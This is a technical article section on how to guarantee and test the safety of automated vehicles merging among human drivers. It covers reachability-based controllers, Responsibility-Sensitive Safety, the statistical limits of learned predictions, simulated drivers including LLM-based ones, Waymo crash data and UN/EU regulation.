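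These estimates determine the size of a backward reachable set, which here contains every situation from which the driver could cause a collision within 2 s whatever the CAV does. A safety controller overrides the planner when the CAV reaches the edge of the set. While trust is high, the calculation considers only the driver's more likely accelerations and turns, so the set is small. As trust falls, the set expands towards one that accounts for every action the human's car can physically perform.

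The table shows the average number of time steps per run in which the safety controller intervened, over 20 simulated runs for each type of driver.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adaptive set | Highway, full set | Highway, adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the CAV | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

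None of these runs ended in a collision. When Tian, Sun and colleagues removed the trust parameter but kept the game, 25% of encounters with the driver who ignored the CAV ended in a collision. When they removed the game but kept the trust parameter, there were no collisions, but the controller intervened in 24.7 time steps with a cooperative driver, compared with 4.7 when it had both. The controller therefore needed both parts to be reliably safe and still make reasonable progress.

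Even if all six settings share one collision rate, 120 adaptive runs without a collision show only that the rate is below 2.5%, at 95% confidence. The driver who ignored the CAV also held constant controls, so the mismatch with the model was visible from the start. If a driver behaves as predicted until 40 m before the merging point and then closes the gap, the planner has no earlier evidence of the mismatch.

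Tian, Sun and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers. The drivers entered the adaptive sets less often than the full ones, but they still entered them, so even the adaptive controller would have intervened in traffic that people handled by themselves.

### The time left when trust falls

Losing trust in a prediction is useful only if the CAV can still do something about it. On a ramp, the most dependable response is to stop before the merging point. At speed v, with a delay r before the brakes act and braking at b, this takes a distance of

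d = vr + v²/(2b).

The table uses a delay of 0.5 s. The higher braking rate is the limit used in *Merging control in mixed traffic with safety guarantees* (Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023), and the lower one represents moderate braking.

| Speed | Braking | Distance needed | Last moment to decide, before arrival at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 5.9 m/s² | 44 m | 2.2 s |
| 20 m/s | 4.0 m/s² | 60 m | 3.0 s |
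| 30 m/s | 5.9 m/s² | 91 m | 3.0 s |
| 30 m/s | 4.0 m/s² | 128 m | 4.2 s |

A CAV that approaches at 20 m/s and plans to arrive at 13.5 s therefore has until 10.5 s to stop with moderate braking.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, show how much losing trust in the driver model sooner can matter. They use the neural network Trajectron++ to predict a Gaussian distribution for a driver's steering and acceleration. Dividing its variance by β, which ranges from 1 down to 0.03, makes the distribution up to 5.8 times as wide. A forward reachable set contains every position the driver could reach in the next 3 s with actions from a central part of this distribution. Recomputing such a set in traffic is normally too slow, so they trained another network in advance to supply it for any range of actions. Checking the set for a collision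 takes 0.0037 s.

Trajectron++ predicts badly in two scenes taken from the nuScenes driving dataset. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the wrong lane, and in the other, a driver runs a stop sign. In both, an automated car approaches at 21 m/s.

| | U-turn, trust updated | U-turn, trust fixed | Stop sign, trust updated | Stop sign, trust fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to stop line at the warning | 52.5 m | 10.5 m | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |
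| Braking | 4.2 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 4.6 m/s² | 10 m/s² |
| Outcome | Stops in time | Collision | Stops in time | Collision |

In each scene the warning came 2.0 s earlier. At 21 m/s the car needs 22 m to stop even when braking at 10 m/s², so both late warnings left too little room to stop.

Two scenes are too few to show how often the method works, particularly since Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest value of β by hand on those same scenes. They also do not state the forward set's coverage. The set uses only the central 7.5% of the widened distribution, a range that at the lowest trust contains about 41% of the network's original distribution. This percentage understates how conservative the set is, because the set includes cases where the driver stays at either end of the range for the full 3 s.

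Detection takes longer when the predictor's errors grow only moderately. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, monitor prediction errors and raise an alarm when the accumulated evidence for a change crosses a threshold. The average detection delay was 8.2 time steps when they knew the new error distribution and 12.4 when they didn't.

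With steps of 0.1 s, a CAV moving at 20 m/s travels 25 m during an alarm delay of 12.4 steps. To stop before the merging point with moderate braking, the CAV must be at least 85 m away from it when the driver's behaviour changes. With steps of 0.5 s, as in nuScenes, that distance is 184 m. The monitor also can't measure the error of a complete forecast until the predicted period has passed. By comparison, the replanning trigger of Le and colleagues gave only 0.65 s of warning when a driver braked 40 m before the merging point.

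In the highway recordings that Guo and Su analysed, prediction errors were mostly small but rose during some manoeuvres, such as lane changes and merging. Neither the number of vehicles nor their speeds reliably indicated the increase. A planner therefore can't count on recognising a dangerous scene before the errors appear.

### Every action a driver could take

A planner can avoid trusting the prediction by allowing for everything a human-driven car can physically do. Suppose the driver predicted to arrive at 10.0 s is 200 m away at 20 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² to a top speed of 36 m/s. The driver could arrive as early as 6.7 s, and there is no latest arrival time because the driver can also stop. To guarantee safety before it starts, a CAV would have to arrive by 4.2 s or wait until the driver has passed.

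Backward reachable sets are less restrictive because they account for the CAV's ability to respond later. They are based only on assumed limits on acceleration and steering, and they cause unnecessary interventions that add delay, as the results with the full sets showed.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, use predictions to narrow these sets. They sort recorded driving into six modes, including steady driving, acceleration, deceleration and turning. Computing the set for each mode takes hours, but they do this in advance, and the controller can switch between stored sets almost instantly. If a driver's actions fit no mode, the controller uses the set that covers every physically possible action.

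In the running example, suppose that steady driving limits the driver's acceleration to between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². The driver then arrives between 9.0 and 11.7 s, so a CAV going second can arrive at 14.2 s. This is only 0.7 s later than with the conformal margin of 1.0 s, but it requires assuming that the driver stays in this mode until the merge.

Li and colleagues state their guarantee as the product of the probability that the predicted trajectory is right and the probability that it belongs to the chosen mode. If each probability is 95%, the guarantee is about 90%. Both probabilities come from models, so a misspecified predictor can also make their product too high.

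The simulations didn't test what happens when the prediction is wrong, because the human's car always followed it exactly. The narrowed sets reduced the automated car's average deviation from its path in five of six cases, with the largest reduction from 4.70 to 2.95 m. In the remaining case, avoiding the other car pushed the automated car against a kerb, and its average deviation grew. The automated car's target speed was only 2 m/s, so the results provide little evidence about motorway merges.

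### Assumptions written as traffic rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the question of what a driver will probably do with limits on what a driver may reasonably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Its basic safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

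d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. During the response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at b_max at most. If everyone keeps within these limits, the rear car never hits the front one.

When both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², a CAV that responds in 0.5 s must stay 40 m behind a human driver, and a human driver who responds in 1.0 s must stay 57 m behind the CAV. If the cars are 5 m long, the human drivers ahead of and behind the CAV must arrive about 5.3 s apart. This is close to the 5.0 s that g = 2.5 s requires when the arrival times are known exactly, and less than the 7.0 s required with a prediction margin of 1.0 s.

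The reduction in safe distance comes from assumptions about people. If the human driver behind needs 1.5 s to respond, the safe distance is 73 m instead of 57 m. A higher b_max protects against harder braking by the car in front but lengthens the CAV's distance, which grows from 40 to 65 m if designers assume that the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should choose these values because the values determine what every road user may assume about the others.

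At a merge, RSS also uses right of way. If a CAV on the ramp doesn't have priority, it is at a safe distance as long as it could respond, brake and stop before entering the main lane. Otherwise, either one car must be clearly ahead of the other with enough braking distance between them, or the ranges of times at which they could reach any shared point must not overlap. Such a range resembles a prediction interval, but its width comes from assumed limits on braking and acceleration rather than from past prediction errors.

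The 2017 paper covers all kinds of crossing routes this way. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) describes that treatment as too general for highway merges and adds separate definitions for cooperative and non-cooperative merging.

The RSS guarantee differs from a 2.5 s gap in that a car following the rules should never cause an accident, but another driver can still hit it.

### Merging without a driver model

Sabouni and colleagues avoid driver predictions by using the safe orders that Cassandras and colleagues describe, in which every CAV merges ahead of another CAV or has enough space behind it. The coordinator ranks the vehicles by distance from the merging point, then chooses a safe order that changes the rank of as few vehicles as possible. It repeats this at every time step, so it updates the order when a human driver speeds up or slows down.

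They compared this policy with the original distance order in VISSIM, using 100 cars. The table gives average travel times.

| Share of CAVs | Nearest vehicle first | Safe order |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.5 s | 17.5 s |
| 40% | 19.2 s | 17.2 s |
| 60% | 18.3 s | 16.9 s |
| 80% | 16.5 s | 16.6 s |

With human drivers alone, the average was 17.7 s. The safe order therefore did not increase overall delay at most shares of CAVs, although individual CAVs had to give up their places. Sabouni and colleagues explain that grouping CAVs avoids hard braking near the merging point. They don't report how often vehicles came too close.

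The policy still needs some assumptions about human drivers. *Optimal Safe Sequencing and Motion Control for Mixed Traffic Roundabouts* (2025), which develops the same approach for roundabouts, assumes that they keep a safe distance from the car ahead and don't overtake, but they may accelerate and disrupt the merging order.

A human driver can deviate from the model after the coordinator stops changing the order, which it does 100 m before the merging point. If a CAV and a human behind it both travel at 20 m/s, the formula of Sabouni and colleagues requires 28 m between their centres at that moment. A human just beyond this distance who accelerates at 2 m/s² gains 25 m in the 5 s before the CAV arrives. If the CAV kept its speed, their centres would then be about 3 m apart, which is less than a car's length, so the cars would collide.

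In such cases, the CAV estimates the driver's aggressiveness from recent motion. It merges ahead if the estimate is below a threshold and otherwise stops at the merging point. Sabouni and colleagues assume that a standard learning method can supply this estimate. Their approach chooses the merging order without a driver model, but it relies on this learned estimate in the last 100 m, where a mistake is hardest to correct.

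### A learned choice with a guaranteed way out

These approaches can be combined so that a wrong prediction costs time instead of safety. The controllers of Tian, Sun and colleagues and Li and colleagues already let a planner pursue its goal until a reachability check takes over. For a CAV that approaches a merge at 20 m/s, the procedure could be:

1. A learned predictor chooses the gap and the arrival time.
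2. The CAV follows this plan while it is more than 60 m from the merging point, because it can still stop.
3. At 60 m, it checks whether the required gap holds for every action the driver could take within assumed limits.
4. If the gap holds, the CAV merges. Otherwise it brakes.

The check is easy to pass when the CAV goes second. If the CAV plans to arrive at 13.5 s, it has to decide at 10.5 s, and a driver predicted to arrive at 10.0 s has usually passed by then. Even if the driver is still 10 m away and brakes at 8 m/s², braking delays the driver's arrival only from 11.0 to 11.06 s.

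A safe gap is much harder to guarantee when the CAV goes first. A CAV that plans to arrive at 6.5 s has to decide at 3.5 s, when the driver is still 130 m away. If the driver accelerates at 3 m/s², they arrive at 8.3 s and the gap is 1.8 s. To guarantee 2.5 s, the CAV would have to arrive by 5.2 s. The worst-case check therefore rules out many of the merges in which a CAV goes ahead of a driver, and these are the merges that depend most on the driver model.

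A CAV loses little by keeping the escape available, but using it can cause a long delay. A CAV that has stopped and then accelerates at 3 m/s² takes 6.7 s to reach 20 m/s and falls 67 m behind traffic moving at that speed, so it needs a gap of about 8.3 s between two human drivers instead of 5.0 s. If drivers arrive at random in the lane it wants to join, the average wait is about 40 s at 1,200 vehicles per hour and about 12 s at 600. A stationary car on a ramp also forces those behind it to brake, so the escape is safe only if they have kept their distance.

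### When no escape exists

Suppose the CAV passed the check because the driver beside it was within the assumed limits, but the driver then exceeds them and blocks the gap. The CAV is 40 m from the end of the ramp at 20 m/s. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 4 m/s², it reaches the end at 12.6 m/s, or 46 km/h. Braking at 5.9 m/s² reduces this to 6.8 m/s. If other cars occupy the lane beside it, no choice of acceleration or steering can keep it on the road without hitting them.

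Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a car surrounded by others on a highway. It can't ensure that the others won't hit it, and avoiding every such position would mean "staying in the parking lot". They therefore require a car to evade a collision only if it can do so without causing another accident.

Better prediction and better road design can both make these situations rarer. In the example, a clear hard shoulder that continues for 20 m beyond the ramp would let the CAV stop with moderate braking, whatever the driver beside it did.

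## Testing the claim and the evidence it needs

Margins, monitors and escape plans all leave some chance that a merge fails. Someone has to decide how small that chance must be and then show that the vehicle meets that limit. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argued that forecasts learned from driving data can't support guarantees at the level public roads require. They put the acceptable chance of failure, ε, at 10⁻⁸ for every 10 seconds of driving. The lowest ε they found in planners of the time was 0.001, and for several kinds of forecast the lowest was 0.01 or 0.05.

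### Why one in a hundred million

Cheng and colleagues estimate from US accident statistics that human drivers fail less than once in ten million 10-second periods. For a car driven one hour a day, that is less than one failure in about 76 years. Their target for automated vehicles is ten times stricter.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gave a similar figure in a footnote to its original text. It suggested that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation could serve as an indicative criterion for bringing these vehicles to market. If a car merges ten times per hour of driving and merging accounts for all the permitted deaths, this allows 10⁻⁸ deaths per merge.

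The two figures cover different events. Cheng and colleagues count every time a driver leaves the predicted region, whether or not anyone gets hurt. At ε = 10⁻⁸ per 10 seconds, a car would have 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ such failures per hour, and it would meet the Commission's figure if no more than one in 36 of them were fatal.

### The test on German motorway traffic

Cheng and colleagues cut highD, a set of trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways, into 10-second pieces. Each model took the first 2 s of a driver's trajectory and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and output a region meant to contain the rest of the trajectory with probability 1 − ε.

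The test conditions made the task easier than it would be on the road. The training data contained close matches for every test case, within 2 feet (0.6 m) over the first 2 s and in similar traffic, so distribution shift played no part. The models were also given in advance the lane each driver would end up in. A driver who left the region counted as a miss only if this happened within the first 2 s of the forecast, because a real planner would have replanned by the end of that time.

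The Gaussian forecasts were adequate down to about ε = 0.01 and highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better at low ε. The noisily rational model behind Fisac and colleagues' planner has the same fault, because in this setting it reduces to a Gaussian. At five standard deviations, the predicted region spread into the neighbouring lanes, since drivers occasionally swerve. A CAV that stayed out of that region would have trouble driving beside a human-driven car.

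A test on artificial data supports the view that the shape of the distribution causes the excess violations. Cheng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 points and checked it on 10 million more from the same source. The fit worked well when the source was Gaussian. When they added uneven noise to the source, violations at low ε were about ten times as frequent as predicted, and more training data didn't help.

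Quantile regression, which was also tested, assumes no shape for the distribution and draws the smallest convex tube containing a share 1 − ε of the training trajectories. It did better than the Gaussian for ε above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because so few trajectories lie outside the tube when ε is small. The smallest ε at which the tube was accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data. If this trend continues down to 10⁻⁸, accurate tubes would need trillions of kilometres of driving data. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

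The projection extends a fitted line by several orders of magnitude, which would be weak evidence by itself. But a result from learning theory gives the same slope. To keep the probability of error below ε, any method needs a number of examples N that grows at least as fast as

(1/ε) ln(1/ε) + V/ε,

where V measures how flexible the model is. A better method can reduce the constant but can't avoid the factor 1/ε.

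Conformal calibration needs 100 million trajectories for the same ε. At 10 s each and 30 m/s, these cover about 30 million kilometres. That is far less than trillions, partly because the conformal guarantee holds only on average, whereas Cheng and colleagues fit a tube to each kind of situation.

The experiment is more than five years old, and motion predictors have improved since. Better predictors narrow the intervals, but observing a one-in-a-million act still takes about a million drivers. Later planners haven't closed the gap in ε either. Bang and colleagues, Lindemann and colleagues, and Chang and Ahmed all tested values between 0.05 and 0.1.

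### Behavioural contracts

Cheng and colleagues propose treating drivers as people who follow rules of interaction, such as signalling their intentions, rather than as purely random. Planners could write these rules down as assume-guarantee contracts, in which each party guarantees certain behaviour, assuming the others keep their own guarantees. For example, a contract could forbid anyone from pretending to yield to a merging vehicle and then speeding up to hit it. Learned models would still predict what a driver will probably do, while the contract would exclude the most dangerous deviations.

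Suppose a driver predicted to arrive at 10.0 s slows down to let the CAV in, and the predicted arrival moves to 12.0 s. A purely statistical planner has to allow for the driver changing their mind, while a planner that relies on a contract can treat the yielding as a commitment and send the CAV first.

The paper contains no experiment with contracts, and some drivers will break them. If one yielding driver in 100,000 speeds up again, a planner that relies on the contract has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵ in those merges, no matter how carefully engineers specified the rule. Measuring that rate takes as much data as measuring any other rare event. But contracts make the assumption explicit, as the traffic rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety do, so investigators can establish after a crash who violated it.

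### Whether other layers make up the difference

A planner with ε = 0.001 may still be safe enough, because few short gaps end in a crash, the CAV can brake after the prediction fails, and the predictor is only one of several safeguards. Cheng and colleagues accept that a car can reach 10⁻⁸ without any single part reaching it, provided the parts fail independently.

Suppose the gap is too short in one merge in 1,000. One short gap in 100 would end in contact if the CAV kept to its plan, and emergency braking fails to prevent the contact one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, the probability of a collision is

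0.001 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁸ per merge.

On these numbers, ε = 0.001 would be good enough.

But suppose heavy spray affects one merge in 100. In spray, the gap is too short in 5% of merges and braking fails 10% of the time. In dry weather, the gap is too short in 0.05% of merges and braking almost never fails. Averaged over all merges, both layers still fail one time in 1,000. The probability of a collision is now

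0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

which is 50 times higher, although no layer's average has changed.

Engineers can reduce this dependence by giving the emergency braking system a different kind of sensor, but that doesn't help when it and the planner make the same mistake about the driver. If both predict that the driver will yield, both respond too late when the driver closes the gap. Cheng and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. In the extreme case, the later layers fail whenever the forecast is wrong, and the collision probability is 0.001. A worst-case check is closer to independent because it uses limits on acceleration instead of a forecast.

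The factor of one in 100 for contact also depends on rare behaviour. With Gaussian errors and C = 1.0 s, a CAV that follows at 13.5 s has a short gap in 5% of merges, but only about one in 125,000 of those short gaps is below 0.5 s. If just one driver in 1,000 arrives more than 3 s late, for example after braking for something on the road, about one short gap in 50 is below 0.5 s. An assessor therefore can't use the Gaussian to estimate how large violations will be, since it failed to predict how often they occur.

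### How many merges a test needs

The most direct evidence is a long series of merges without a failure. If each merge fails independently with probability ε, the chance of no failure in n merges is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of ε or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

Turned round, n merges without a failure show that the rate is below about 3/n.

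| ε per merge | Merges needed without a failure | One car, ten merges a day | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 6 days | 9 minutes |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 300 days | 7 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 820 years | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 82,000 years | 82 years |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 474 million merges. A vehicle whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ per merge has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million merges without a failure. To have a good chance of passing, it needs a rate well below the target. At a true rate of 10⁻⁹, the chance is 74%.

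In the worked example, testing each layer separately in ordinary traffic still takes 300 million merges. Engineers need only 3,000 merges to check that the gap is too short in no more than one merge in 1,000. But to check that braking fails no more than one time in 1,000, they need about 3,000 occasions on which only braking can prevent contact, and these arise in one merge in 100,000. Engineers can stage the emergencies instead, but then they have to show that staged emergencies resemble the ones that follow a wrong prediction.

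Near misses are more common than crashes and give an earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises European Commission work from October 2026 on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it ranked the crash as more dangerous in 88% of random pairs of one crash and one stretch of normal driving. Chance would give 50%. This distance is useful for noticing that a fleet has become riskier, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would be false. The number of near misses per crash may also differ between automated and human-driven cars.

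### Recordings, simulators, tracks and roads

No single source of evidence combines realistic human reactions with enough rare events.

| Evidence | Do drivers react to the CAV? | What it tests well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | No | Coverage of the predictor | Reactions to the planner |
| Simulated drivers | Only as the model allows | Software errors and very large numbers of merges | Behaviour the model leaves out |
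| Test track | Yes, but they know it is a test | Braking and staged conflicts | Natural frequency of conflicts |
| Public roads | Yes | Outcomes of the whole system | Very rare failures, and which layer prevented a crash |

Almost all the evidence for learned arrival-time guarantees comes from the first two rows of the table. Bang and colleagues checked coverage on 100 recorded drivers, and Le and colleagues ran their planner among simulated ones. Only simulation can supply hundreds of millions of merges in a reasonable time, and a test on that scale depends heavily on how the simulated drivers behave.

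### Simulated drivers who cannot crash

In *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out that vehicles following this model never collide as long as the required braking stays within physical limits. They conclude that the model is therefore unsuitable for evaluating driving safety, like any car-following model designed to be safe. Bang and colleagues used a modified version of the model for the human drivers in their simulation.

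The reason lies in the model's braking term,

−a(s*/s)², with s* = s₀ + Tv + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here s is the distance to the car ahead, v is the driver's speed, and Δv is how much faster the driver is going than that car. The other constants are the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the preferred time gap T, and the distance s₀ kept in standing traffic.

Suppose a CAV merges at 10 m/s only 10 m ahead of a human driver travelling at 20 m/s. With a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.5 s and s₀ = 2 m, the formula gives a braking rate of about 105 m/s², more than ten times what a car can do. If the simulator limits braking to 8 m/s², the simulated driver still avoids the CAV with 3.75 m to spare, because the model has no reaction time. A planner could therefore make this merge thousands of times in simulation without a collision, but a real driver who needs one second to react would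 hit the CAV before starting to brake.

### Language models as merging drivers

Engineers can also build simulated drivers from neural networks trained on human behaviour. In one of the most detailed comparisons for merging, *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) used large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots. It tested two 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training them on any driving data.

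Mohammad and colleagues had separate copies of the same model control two cars approaching a merge on a Y-shaped track, where neither car had priority. Once a second, each copy received the cars' speeds and positions as text and returned planned accelerations for the next 4 s. They ran 110 trials per model, with 11 combinations of starting speed and distance, and compared the results with 962 collision-free trials in which pairs of people had driven the same merge in a simulator.

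People were more likely to go first when they were on course to reach the merging point further ahead of the other car. Both models reproduced this pattern, and the effect was exactly as strong for o3 as for people.

Neither Gemini nor o3 reproduced the effect of relative speed seen in people. For the same projected lead at the merging point, people were less likely to go first if they started faster. The faster car in such a pair starts further back, so its driver sees the other car ahead. According to the fitted coefficients, a speed advantage of 0.8 m/s reduces a person's chance of going first from 50% to about 7%. The same advantage raises Gemini's chance to about 84%, and it had no clear effect on o3's.

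| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap at the merging point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Collisions | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, but Gemini collided nine times as often. The average excludes trials that ended in a collision, so an assessor who checked only the average would have accepted a simulator with a badly wrong collision rate.

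Small changes to the instructions also altered the models' behaviour. When Mohammad and colleagues removed each model's previous plan from its instructions, o3 began to respond to relative speed as people do, but its average gap grew to 10.63 m. The same change made Gemini's behaviour less human-like on two of the five patterns checked. The researchers conclude that such models aren't yet validated substitutes for human drivers. Newer models may do better, but they would need the same detailed comparison.

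The choice of simulated driver could decide a CAV's test result. A planner that relies on cooperation would look safe among drivers who behave like o3, since nearly all of them adjust their speed to help resolve the conflict, but it might crash often among drivers who behave like Gemini. To support an arrival-time guarantee, a simulator has to match how late human drivers arrive when someone merges beside them, including the rare drivers who brake hard or close the gap.

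### Crash records from a driverless fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes the largest relevant record from public roads. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crash rates with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The last two columns give the rates per 10-second period, assuming an average speed of 20 mph.

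| Crashes | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per 10 s | Waymo, per 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer serious ones. The benchmark for injury crashes is corrected for crashes that people don't report to the police, and without that correction the reduction would still be about 74%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'.

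These rates are in the range that Cheng and colleagues thought learned forecasts couldn't guarantee. They don't refute that claim, because a crash record and a bound on a predictor measure different things. The record reflects every layer that prevented a crash, as well as other drivers' efforts to avoid one, and doesn't depend on exchangeability. But it describes past driving and can't show how often Waymo's predictions were wrong. If its assumptions hold, a conformal bound applies to the next driver before the merge, but it covers only that driver's arrival time.

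The record also provides little evidence about motorway merging. Waymo compares crashes on surface streets only, because it doesn't yet have enough motorway miles. Among the crash types closest to a failed merge, same-direction sideswipes accounted for 12 injury crashes, against a benchmark of 68. Front-to-rear collisions accounted for 88 against 169, a much smaller percentage reduction.

Waymo has driven too little for a statistical comparison of deaths. Demonstrating the Commission's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death. At 20 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to less than half of that. The figures also pool many software versions, so a change to the merging planner could make older miles poor evidence. Waymo says the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. It judges that in a safety case before each release.

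### What standards and regulators ask for

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires one but sets no numerical pass mark. ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a predictor runs correctly but makes a wrong prediction about a driver. Developers who follow it set acceptance criteria and look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about.

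The European regulation of 2022 also lets the manufacturer choose the criteria. Its figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is only indicative, and the manufacturer may use another measure if it shows that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

The newest international rules go further in this direction. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect through each country's own legislation. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is still pending. A United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than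 a fifth of them do.

Neither text sets a value for ε. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, describes the regulation's approach as safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and write a safety case. They must also test their vehicles virtually, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor them after release. UN News (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. A manufacturer that relied on simulated merges would therefore have to justify its simulated drivers.

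According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft rules required an automated vehicle to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than the average in Waymo's comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo would like to compare crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

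Under all these rules, a 90% or 99.9% bound on arrival times can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer still has to explain what the bound implies about the risk of injury.

### Questions for an assessor

- Which event does ε limit, for what unit of driving, and how many of these events would end in contact?
- Did the calibration drivers meet this version of the planner, or only other human drivers?
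- How often did the intervals miss in the merges the CAV chose to make?
- How many independent merges does the evidence contain, once drivers in the same queue count as one?
- Which of the other layers rely on the same forecast or fail in the same weather?
- Do the simulated drivers sometimes brake late, block the gap and crash, and how do those rates compare with people's?
- Who counts missed predictions after release, and what result would make the operator widen the margin or stop merging?
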